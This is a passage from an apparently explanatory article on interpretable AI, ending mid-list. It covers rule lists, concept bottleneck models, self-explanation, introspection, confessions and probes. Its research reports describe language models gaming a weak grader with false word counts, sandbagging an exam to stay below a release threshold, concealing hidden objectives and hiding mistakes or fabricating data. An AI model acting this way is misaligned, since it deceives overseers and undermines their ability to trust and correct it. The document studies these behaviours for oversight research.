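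Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

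On the Florida data, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. The explanation of any prediction is the first rule that applies. The list's faults are also easy to find. It predicts an arrest for every 18-year-old man, even one with no record, and a defence lawyer can object to that without hiring an expert.

CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f\text{ misclassifies person }i]+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(f)$$

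where $n$ is the number of people in the training data and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

A scoring system instead adds up a few whole-number points. Rudin prints one, also learned by an algorithm, that adds a point for being 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one for being 40 or older. The remaining points depend on prior arrests. A total of $s$ points corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{1-s})$ of arrest within three years. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests scores 1, for a probability of 50%, and a 45-year-old with none scores −1, for a probability of 11.9%.

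### Additive models and the asthma case

An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each input:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$$

Risk might fall as income rises to some level and then stay flat, and anyone can see this by plotting the curve. A purely additive model has no joint effects for a method such as SHAP to divide among the inputs, so it cannot represent the earlier loan example, in which a missed payment and a low income together subtract 15 points more than their separate effects. Developers can add a term for such a pair and plot it as a small heatmap.

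The best-known argument for readable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors knew this was medically wrong. Hospitals had treated asthmatic patients as emergencies, often sending them straight to intensive care, and this care worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

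The rule therefore described the data accurately, but a hospital that followed it would have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they could not tell what similar patterns it had also learned. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on pneumonia data and found the asthma effect again, this time as a visible term that lowered the predicted risk. An expert can set such a term to zero without changing the rest of the model. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is riskier, because other inputs that correlate with asthma may take over its effect.

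Doctors had to supply the reason for the pattern, because the readable model didn't contain it. They noticed the problem because the pattern contradicted what they already knew. They might have missed a misleading term that looked medically reasonable.

### Why a simple model can be as accurate

The DARPA announcement that launched the agency's explainable AI programme included a graph in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin notes that the graph has no units and is not based on data. Rudin reports that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on carefully prepared tables of meaningful facts. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions more than changing the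 algorithm would have.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. According to Rudin, the readable and black-box models performed equally well on the contest data.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Let the *Rashomon set* be all the models in some family $\mathcal{F}$ whose error $L$ is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

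$$R(\varepsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le \min_{g\in\mathcal{F}}L(g)+\varepsilon\}$$

Many different models often fit a limited amount of noisy data about equally well, so this set can be large. A large and varied set probably includes a simple model. As evidence that such sets are common, Rudin points out that very different algorithms often reach about the same accuracy on the same data. Developers therefore have a good reason to look for a readable model before they settle for a black box, although one may not exist. The loan applicant still faces a problem, because two equally accurate models may disagree about the same person, and reading one of them doesn't explain why the bank chose it over the other.

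Readable models take more work to build, and Rudin thinks they are also harder to profit from, since a company can hardly charge for each use of three published rules. Rudin therefore suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

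### Self-explaining neural networks and prototypes

A photograph has no ready-made columns such as age or income, and rules about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts neural networks designed to be readable into five families, according to whether their explanations consist of attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules.

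Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They replace the pixels with a small number of concepts $h_i(x)$, each measuring how strongly some pattern is present, and let the weights $\theta_i(x)$ depend on the input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x)$$

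One part of the network computes the concepts and another computes the weights. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their weights.

Without some restriction, the part that computes the weights could do all the work, and the weights would explain nothing. Take a model with one concept equal to its one input, $h(x)=x$, and a weight $\theta(x)=x$, so that $f(x)=x^2$. At $x=3$ the stated weight is 3, but the output actually rises at a rate of 6, because the weight changes along with the input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty to the training objective:

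$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\bigl\|\nabla_x f(x)-\theta(x)^{\top}J_x^h(x)\bigr\|$$

The first term is the actual rate at which the output changes with each input. The second is the rate that the stated weights imply, where $J_x^h$ records how each concept changes with each input. In the example, the penalty is $|6-3|=3$, and it would be zero if the weight stayed constant. Training favours weights that barely change between similar inputs, so the network behaves like a linear model near each one. A setting controls how much accuracy the developer will give up for this stability.

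Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that these networks performed about as well as ordinary ones on handwritten digits, small standard datasets and COMPAS scores. The network learns its concepts without names, so people have to interpret each one from the training examples that activate it most. One digit concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. If a concept's examples have nothing obvious in common, people can't tell what it means, and knowing its exact weight doesn't help them.

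*Prototype networks* explain their classification of a new picture by comparing it with old ones. Rudin describes a design by Chen, Li and colleagues called "This Looks Like That". During training, the network selects parts of photographs that are typical of each class, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new photograph, it measures how closely any part of the photograph resembles each prototype, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. For a clay-coloured sparrow, the explanation consists of matches to the head, throat, feathers and belly of sparrows in the training photographs.

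Rudin reports that the prototype networks were about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The matches determine the answer, unlike a heatmap computed afterwards. But the network calculates similarity from its internal activations, so a user sees that two heads match without learning whether the reason was colour, shape or lighting.

### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use concepts that experts have already named. The first part of a *concept bottleneck model* predicts these concepts from the input, $\hat{c}=g(x)$, and the second predicts the answer from the concepts alone, $\hat{y}=f(\hat{c})$. They built one model to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space, and another to identify 200 bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. Developers need training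 data in which people have labelled the concepts, but users of the finished model don't have to supply these labels.

A user can trace a mistake to a concept's score, correct the score and see the answer change. Suppose that, in a simplified model, the arthritis grade is 0.2 + 0.6 × (joint narrowing) + 0.5 × (bone spurs). For one X-ray, the first part of the model outputs 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, so the grade is 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.8. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, which corrects the grade to 0.8.

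Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with scores radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. No radiologist used the system in this experiment, and the bird version assumed that the expert never mislabeled a concept.

The researchers trained the models in three ways. In an *independent* model, the second part learns from the true concepts. In a *sequential* model, it learns from the first part's predictions. In a *joint* model, both parts train together, so the first part can adjust the concepts to improve the final answer.

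| Model | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |

For the X-rays, readability did not reduce accuracy, and a concept model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. This may be because doctors define the arthritis grade using much the same concepts. For the birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two models' rates were over 6 points higher. When the researchers pasted each bird onto a kind of background that the training photographs had paired with a different species, the concept models misidentified 48% to 50% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

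The researchers also tried to recover the doctors' concepts from an ordinary network with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The probe's typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the concept models. A probe on one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's networks did no better than the one on the ordinary network, so a network designed to be readable won't necessarily learn the concepts its users have in mind.

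### Concept leakage

In one joint model, which the researchers had trained to prioritize predicting the arthritis grade far above predicting the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. This would be expected if the concept scores also contained information about other things in the X-ray, a problem known as *concept leakage*. For example, a spur score might be 1.52 instead of 1.50, and the second part of the model could learn that the extra 0.02 indicates something other than spurs. Correcting the score to 1.50 would then remove that useful information along with the mistake.

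*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these models have no real bottleneck, because training ensures that each concept can be predicted from its own part of the network but does not stop that part from containing other information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to examine what the concept scores responded to in the input and found that the scores didn't correspond to anything meaningful there, though this finding is only as reliable as those methods.

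De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. They replaced the bird concepts in an earlier type of bottleneck model with random words, and the model still came close to the accuracy of a black box while using only one or two "concepts" per prediction. Its designers had assigned each concept to particular species and labelled it only on photographs of those species, so learning a concept is almost the same as learning the species, whatever the concept is called.

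*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two common remedies. Developers can train the two parts separately, so that the second never learns to use the hidden information, or force every concept to be either present or absent. Both remedies restrict what the second part can use, and the bird results suggest that this can reduce accuracy.

De Santis and colleagues' method, which MIT publicised in March 2026, limits the number of concepts behind each prediction and tries to choose better ones. It starts with a trained black-box image model:

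1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active patterns at a time, finds candidate concepts.
2. A language model that can process images, GPT-4.1, names each concept after comparing pictures that activate it with pictures that don't.
3. The same language model marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures.
4. The researchers train a concept layer on these labels, and then a linear model that predicts the answer from as few concepts as possible.

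Researchers measured how many concepts were needed to cover 95% of the contributions to a prediction, and compared models that needed five on average.

| Task | Black box | New method | Best earlier concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of objects | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

Making the model readable still lowers its performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, and De Santis told MIT News in *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* that black boxes outperform the method. But readability lets a doctor find some errors. The model mistook one skin lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it had wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the answer.

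Limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. With about five concepts per prediction, the named concepts did better than random words, but with ten or more this advantage mostly disappeared. Even with few concepts, the random-word models did much better than chance. De Santis and colleagues also point out that only the final step of a concept bottleneck model is readable. A user can see that the blue-gray nests led to the diagnosis, but not why the network detected nests that weren't there.

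### Readable language models

Language models are harder to make readable because they can write about almost anything, so no expert can list all the concepts in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried simplifying the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models, so each unit had few connections to trace.

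The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each network that could perform a simple task with all the other units frozen at their average values. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a piece of text. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, a second records which kind it is, and a later step copies that information to the place where the text ends.

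Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close too few brackets, and the full model made this mistake. Ordinary models of similar ability made it too. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict errors they had not yet seen.

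*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most capable systems, and suggest using them to study patterns that may also occur in ordinary models.

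Other developers add a concept layer to a language model. CB-LLM, a 2024 design, does this for both classifying and generating text, and its developers report that it classifies about as accurately as ordinary models. *Steerling-8B* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, applies the same idea to a larger model with 8 billion parameters. The model splits its internal state into about 33,000 labeled concepts, about 100,000 discovered during training, and a remainder. These parts add up to the score for each possible next word, so the software can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed.

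Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* compares the model with others of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the table doesn't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance. All of them are also far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Guide Labs ran a better test by training smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that this reduction does not grow with scale. However, the largest of these runs used about 250 times less computing power than Steerling-8B, and Steerling-8B's prediction error was somewhat higher than the company had extrapolated from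 the smaller models.

Guide Labs reports that more than 84% of the contribution to each word comes from the concept layer. This figure includes the discovered concepts, which people have not labeled, so it overstates how much of the output a reader could understand. The company kept the unexplained remainder because training without it made the model noticeably less capable.

In a forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a reader objected that training a model to match labelled concepts might only make it look interpretable. The concepts do affect the output, because their contributions add up to it, but the labels could still be wrong or incomplete, as in other bottleneck models. Guide Labs tested this by strengthening a concept inside the model and checking whether the text changed to match. At first, strengthening about a third of the concepts, most of them uncommon, never produced a matching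 change. The company then trained the model specifically to make these changes, and the average score for expressing the chosen concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

### Elton's proposal

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (2020), medical imaging researcher Daniel Elton doubts that people can reduce a powerful neural network to a few readable rules. Elton argues that such networks work largely by interpolating between their training examples. He proposes that a system should explain each decision and state its confidence in both the decision and the explanation. If a program were 95% confident that a growth is malignant but only 40% confident in its explanation, a doctor could take the diagnosis seriously and ignore the explanation. Elton also wants a "warning light" for inputs unlike anything in the training data, because interpolation is unreliable for them.

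Elton requires the explanation to relate to how the system reached its decision, but a separate confidence score would not ensure this. In an additive model, the explanation is the calculation itself, so it is certain to be faithful. In Elton's design, however, a black box may produce the decision, the explanation and both confidence scores. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes this as dangerous, because training on explanations that people wrote or approved makes the model's explanations plausible rather than faithful, and it identifies no way to correct this.

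## Asking the model to explain itself in words

Language models already do part of what Elton proposed. If a bank used one to assess loan applications, a loan officer could type "Why did you refuse this one?" and read a reply within seconds. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out that only specialists can follow studies of a network's internal computation. Almost anyone can read a model's explanation of itself, and the model can adjust its vocabulary and level of detail to the reader. The applicant could get two plain sentences and the regulator a full page, and either could ask a follow-up question.

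The model may also have information that is hard to get from outside. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) hope that people will one day be able to ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of laboriously analysing its workings. The model's answers would help only if they were faithful.

### Reasoning before the answer, or a rationale after it

A language model writes one token at a time, computing each one from all the text so far, including what it has already written. It therefore matters whether the explanation comes before or after the answer.

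A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, so it can affect the answer. If the model writes that the applicant's debts take up 70% of their income and then writes "refuse", that calculation may have produced the refusal. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) notes that a chain of thought often makes answers to complex problems more accurate, which implies that the model can use what it has written. But the activations may already favour a refusal before the model writes any reasoning, in which case the text only leads up to a conclusion that was already settled. The text can also omit an influence, such as the applicant's postcode, that affected both the reasoning and the answer.

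A rationale written after the answer can't have caused it. Once the model has answered "refuse" to a loan application, it has to continue with something that fits that answer. Debts and missed payments would fit well, whether or not they affected the decision. Such a rationale can be faithful only if the model can recover what led to the answer.

Asking a model for an explanation can change its decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which prompts that requested explanations affected the accuracy of the predictions. An officer who asks for reasons in the original prompt may therefore get a different decision than the model would have made without the request.

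### Can a model report on its own computation?

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting one token after another. LIME and SHAP compute their explanations from the model's behaviour, but in Sarkar's view a self-explanation has no such connection to the process that produced the answer and only resembles the justifications people write. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe.

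Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases. When a user asks a chatbot to explain an answer, Sarkar wants it to state that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then to offer arguments for and against the answer. People could use these to think critically about the answer without mistaking the arguments for its cause.

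The argument depends on the model having no access to its earlier computation when it writes the explanation, which is doubtful within a single conversation. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, note that a language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which gives it access to the activations behind that text as well as the words. The model may still not use this information to explain itself.

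*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude's statements about itself depend on its earlier activations. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, Claude Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test and added the activation pattern for "bread" while Claude processed the sentence. Claude replied more often that it had meant to say "bread". The visible text was the same both times, so the earlier activations must have made the difference. When Lindsey added the pattern only after the forced reply, it had no similar effect.

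This is good evidence that self-reports can sometimes draw on earlier computation. But when Claude accepted the word as its own, it also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, and the reason is the part of an explanation that a refused applicant needs.

In another experiment, Claude had to detect and name a concept that Lindsey had added to its activations. Lindsey counted a success only if Claude reported the addition before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words. Under the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing added, none of the publicly released models reported an addition. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable", and the experiment is unlike ordinary use. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may perform differently.

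Binder and colleagues reasoned that a model with special access to itself should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even one trained on the same examples of that behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" and trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. They then trained GPT-4o further, which changed its answers. Its predictions matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although this further training included no questions about itself.

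*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for such results. Differences in two models' training data or built-in tendencies could make each one better at predicting itself without any introspection. Lindsey describes a related criticism by Song and colleagues, who found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Llama's advantage in predicting itself may only reflect this, since no model is more similar to Llama than Llama itself.

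A model that can predict its own output may still be unable to explain it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked to predict the second character of its answer may simulate the answer internally and read off that character, which would give it no information about why it gave that answer. Their models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their own answers, a test much closer to explanation. GPT-4o predicted these changes in Llama's answers with 76.5% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself.

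Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did find that a model had an advantage in explaining its own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answers changed without the hint. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. The copy was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same task and 8.9% for Qwen without the training. Llama is about the same size as Qwen, whereas Binder and colleagues had used a stronger model for comparison, which may partly explain the different result.

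Without special training, models' statements about themselves are much less informative. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between how models described their own behaviour and how they behaved. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Asking them about AI assistants in general raised the correlation to 0.16, so whatever they got right may not have been specific to themselves.

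Training a model to behave in a certain way doesn't teach it to report that behaviour. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), researchers trained a model to avoid certain ingredients. This raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but its score for stating these constraints when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5.

### Rewarding explanations that mention the real influence

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) calculates a reward from the model's own decisions instead of training on explanations that people wrote or approved. One example is a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose the model answers "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Nothing else in the question changed, so a faithful explanation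 of the new answer should mention "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the decision and 0 if it didn't, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for each explanation is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } M=I\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and the software reinforced those that scored better than the rest. The insertion had changed the decision in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn only half the possible reward.

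The researchers measured faithfulness over a whole dataset with a score called *Phi-CCT*, which is the correlation between $I$ and $M$:

$$\text{Phi-CCT}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

In the cases where the insertion mattered, $a$ explanations mentioned it and $b$ didn't. In the cases where it didn't matter, $c$ explanations mentioned it and $d$ didn't. A score of 1 means explanations mention insertions exactly when they matter, and 0 means the mentions are unrelated to influence. If explanations mention 40 of 50 insertions that mattered and 10 of 50 that didn't, the score is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500 = 0.6.

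The scores started near zero and rose to the following levels on test questions from the same datasets:

| Inserted text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A random word, such as "secretly" | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| An opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If both kinds of error are equally common, a score of 0.664 means the explanation is right about the insertion in roughly 83 of 100 cases. The training also carried over to datasets the models had not trained on, with scores of up to 0.691.

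The researchers also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. These models learned to detect the influence but still left it out of their explanations, often writing that the word had not affected the decision. They disclosed it only when the researchers rewarded the explanations themselves.

The training carried over poorly from one kind of insertion to the other. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on opinions. Training on opinions did not help Llama with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. This is a serious limitation because the influences on a real loan decision are not words that a researcher inserted. A model that has learned to mention a teacher's opinion may still fail to mention that an applicant's postcode affected its decision.

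The scores may also overstate the improvement. Cheah and colleagues labelled which insertions mattered using the model's decisions before training. They acknowledge that the trained model's decisions may have drifted towards these labels, which would raise the scores without improving disclosure. The explanations also became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, so they may give people less context for judging a decision.

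### Confessions

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI describes training a model to report whether it followed its instructions. The report, called a *confession*, is a second output that the model produces on request after its main answer. It lists every instruction and objective that the answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a task and admits it keeps the reward for the task and earns another for the confession.

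In one example, the model had to write a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. The first sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 words in the published English translation. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not followed the length instruction and that the labels were wrong.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model complied. If it had broken instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have left about 11% of its failures unconfessed.

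A model could learn to deceive the grader that scores its confessions. To test this, OpenAI used a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting words to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the grader with false word counts in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually confessed nearly 100% of its failures.

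Barak and colleagues think this happened because telling the truth was easier than lying. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing by cheating, so cheating gets more reward on average. When the model writes its confession, denying the cheating might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can support an admission by pointing to the trick it used, and if the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating gets more reward than denying it.

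This reasoning is strongest for obvious cheating. A grader can easily check one admitted fault, but to check a claim of full compliance, it must look for every possible fault in the answer. A model could therefore learn to deny faults that the grader is unlikely to find.

A model also can't confess an error it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions involved unclear instructions or mistakes that the model had not recognised. If a model misreads an applicant's income and refuses the loan, its confession may state that it followed every instruction, because it hasn't detected the misreading. Confessions would therefore help much more with deliberate shortcuts than with honest mistakes.

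A confession may also leave out the reason for a failure. Barak and colleagues tested whether a model would admit to deliberately doing badly on an exam after learning that a score above 50% would prevent its release. A newer round of confession training appeared to make results on this test worse. In most of the cases where the confession fell short, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. In many tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, a monitoring system also did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. Confessions still work, however, when a model writes no chain of thought.

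Training a model to admit one kind of fault can make it more likely to admit another. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes. When questioned, the model then tended to admit to hidden objectives too, even when its prompt pressured it to conceal them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) warns that both this method and confessions change the weights the model uses for its ordinary answers, which could make those answers worse. It proposes training a separate add-on for honest reports and switching it off while the model writes its main answer.

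Companies cannot assume that models will be honest without such training. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, as Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that honesty about failure can also depend on chance. They trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, varying only the random choices, and rewarded only correct answers. The models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Even changing how the software grouped its calculations, which affected only rounding, could greatly change how often a model admitted failure.

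Feng and colleagues saw similar variation in how often models wrote "Thanks for the question" when the training examples gave no rule for using the phrase. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of the 20 finished models followed the rule perfectly. Rewarding admissions directly, as OpenAI does with confessions, might make admissions similarly consistent, but the researchers did not test this.

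## Reading the explanation from the model's internal computation

A language model's explanation for refusing a loan may leave out the real influence, and changing the application can show that the answer depends on some fact without showing how. Some researchers therefore look for the explanation in the model's activations, the numbers from which it computes its answer. They can also alter the activations to test a proposed cause. If they suspect that the applicant's postcode led to the refusal, they first have to find the part of the activations that represents the postcode among thousands of unlabelled numbers. They can then change that part, leave the application as it is, and see whether the decision changes.

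### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is the probe, which Koh and colleagues used to look for doctors' concepts in an ordinary network. To build one, a researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each input (rural or urban postcode, for example) and fits a weight to every number in the activation. A linear probe then computes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability that the property is present. A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. It also can't show that the model uses the information, since a model may register a postcode that has no effect on its decision.

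Probes can stop working if the model continues training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes fell to almost chance accuracy within 1,500 more training steps. The information was still in the activations, and a simple mathematical adjustment restored the probes.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for patterns without labels. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a restricted code. In an SAE the input is an activation, and the restriction is that only a few of the many units in the code can be active at once:

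$$h\approx b+\sum_{i} a_i d_i,\qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } a_i \text{ nonzero}$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern, called an *internal feature*, and $a_i$ is its strength in this activation. The SAE might split the activation for a loan application into a strong "missed payment" feature and a weak "rural address" feature. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) set $k$ directly to avoid balancing accurate reconstruction against a penalty for using many features. They note that language models learn so many concepts that an SAE must be very large to recover all the relevant ones.

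The features have no names at first, so a person or another language model labels each one by describing what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that sparse autoencoder training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not people can understand them. A label can also fit the examples but describe something that merely tends to occur alongside the pattern that activates the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can even produce interpretations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters to the model's behaviour.

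### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is an estimate of how internal features led to a particular output. Researchers first train a substitute for parts of the network, built from sparse features so that its components are visible. They then use gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and draw these contributions as arrows.

Šekrst and Geld describe a well-known example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted a California feature, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This change would probably not have produced California's capital if the graph had been wrong about the role of "Texas".

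The features belong to the substitute model, which might compute the same outputs as Claude in a different way. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment reduces this problem, because the researchers observed the original model's answer. But each graph takes a lot of human work, so researchers can't make one for every answer a deployed model gives.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a method that describes activations in English. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses text as its restricted code, in place of a list of features. It works in three steps:

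1. Software runs some text through the model under study and records the activation at one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *verbalizer*, a copy of the model, receives this activation where a word would normally go in its prompt. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
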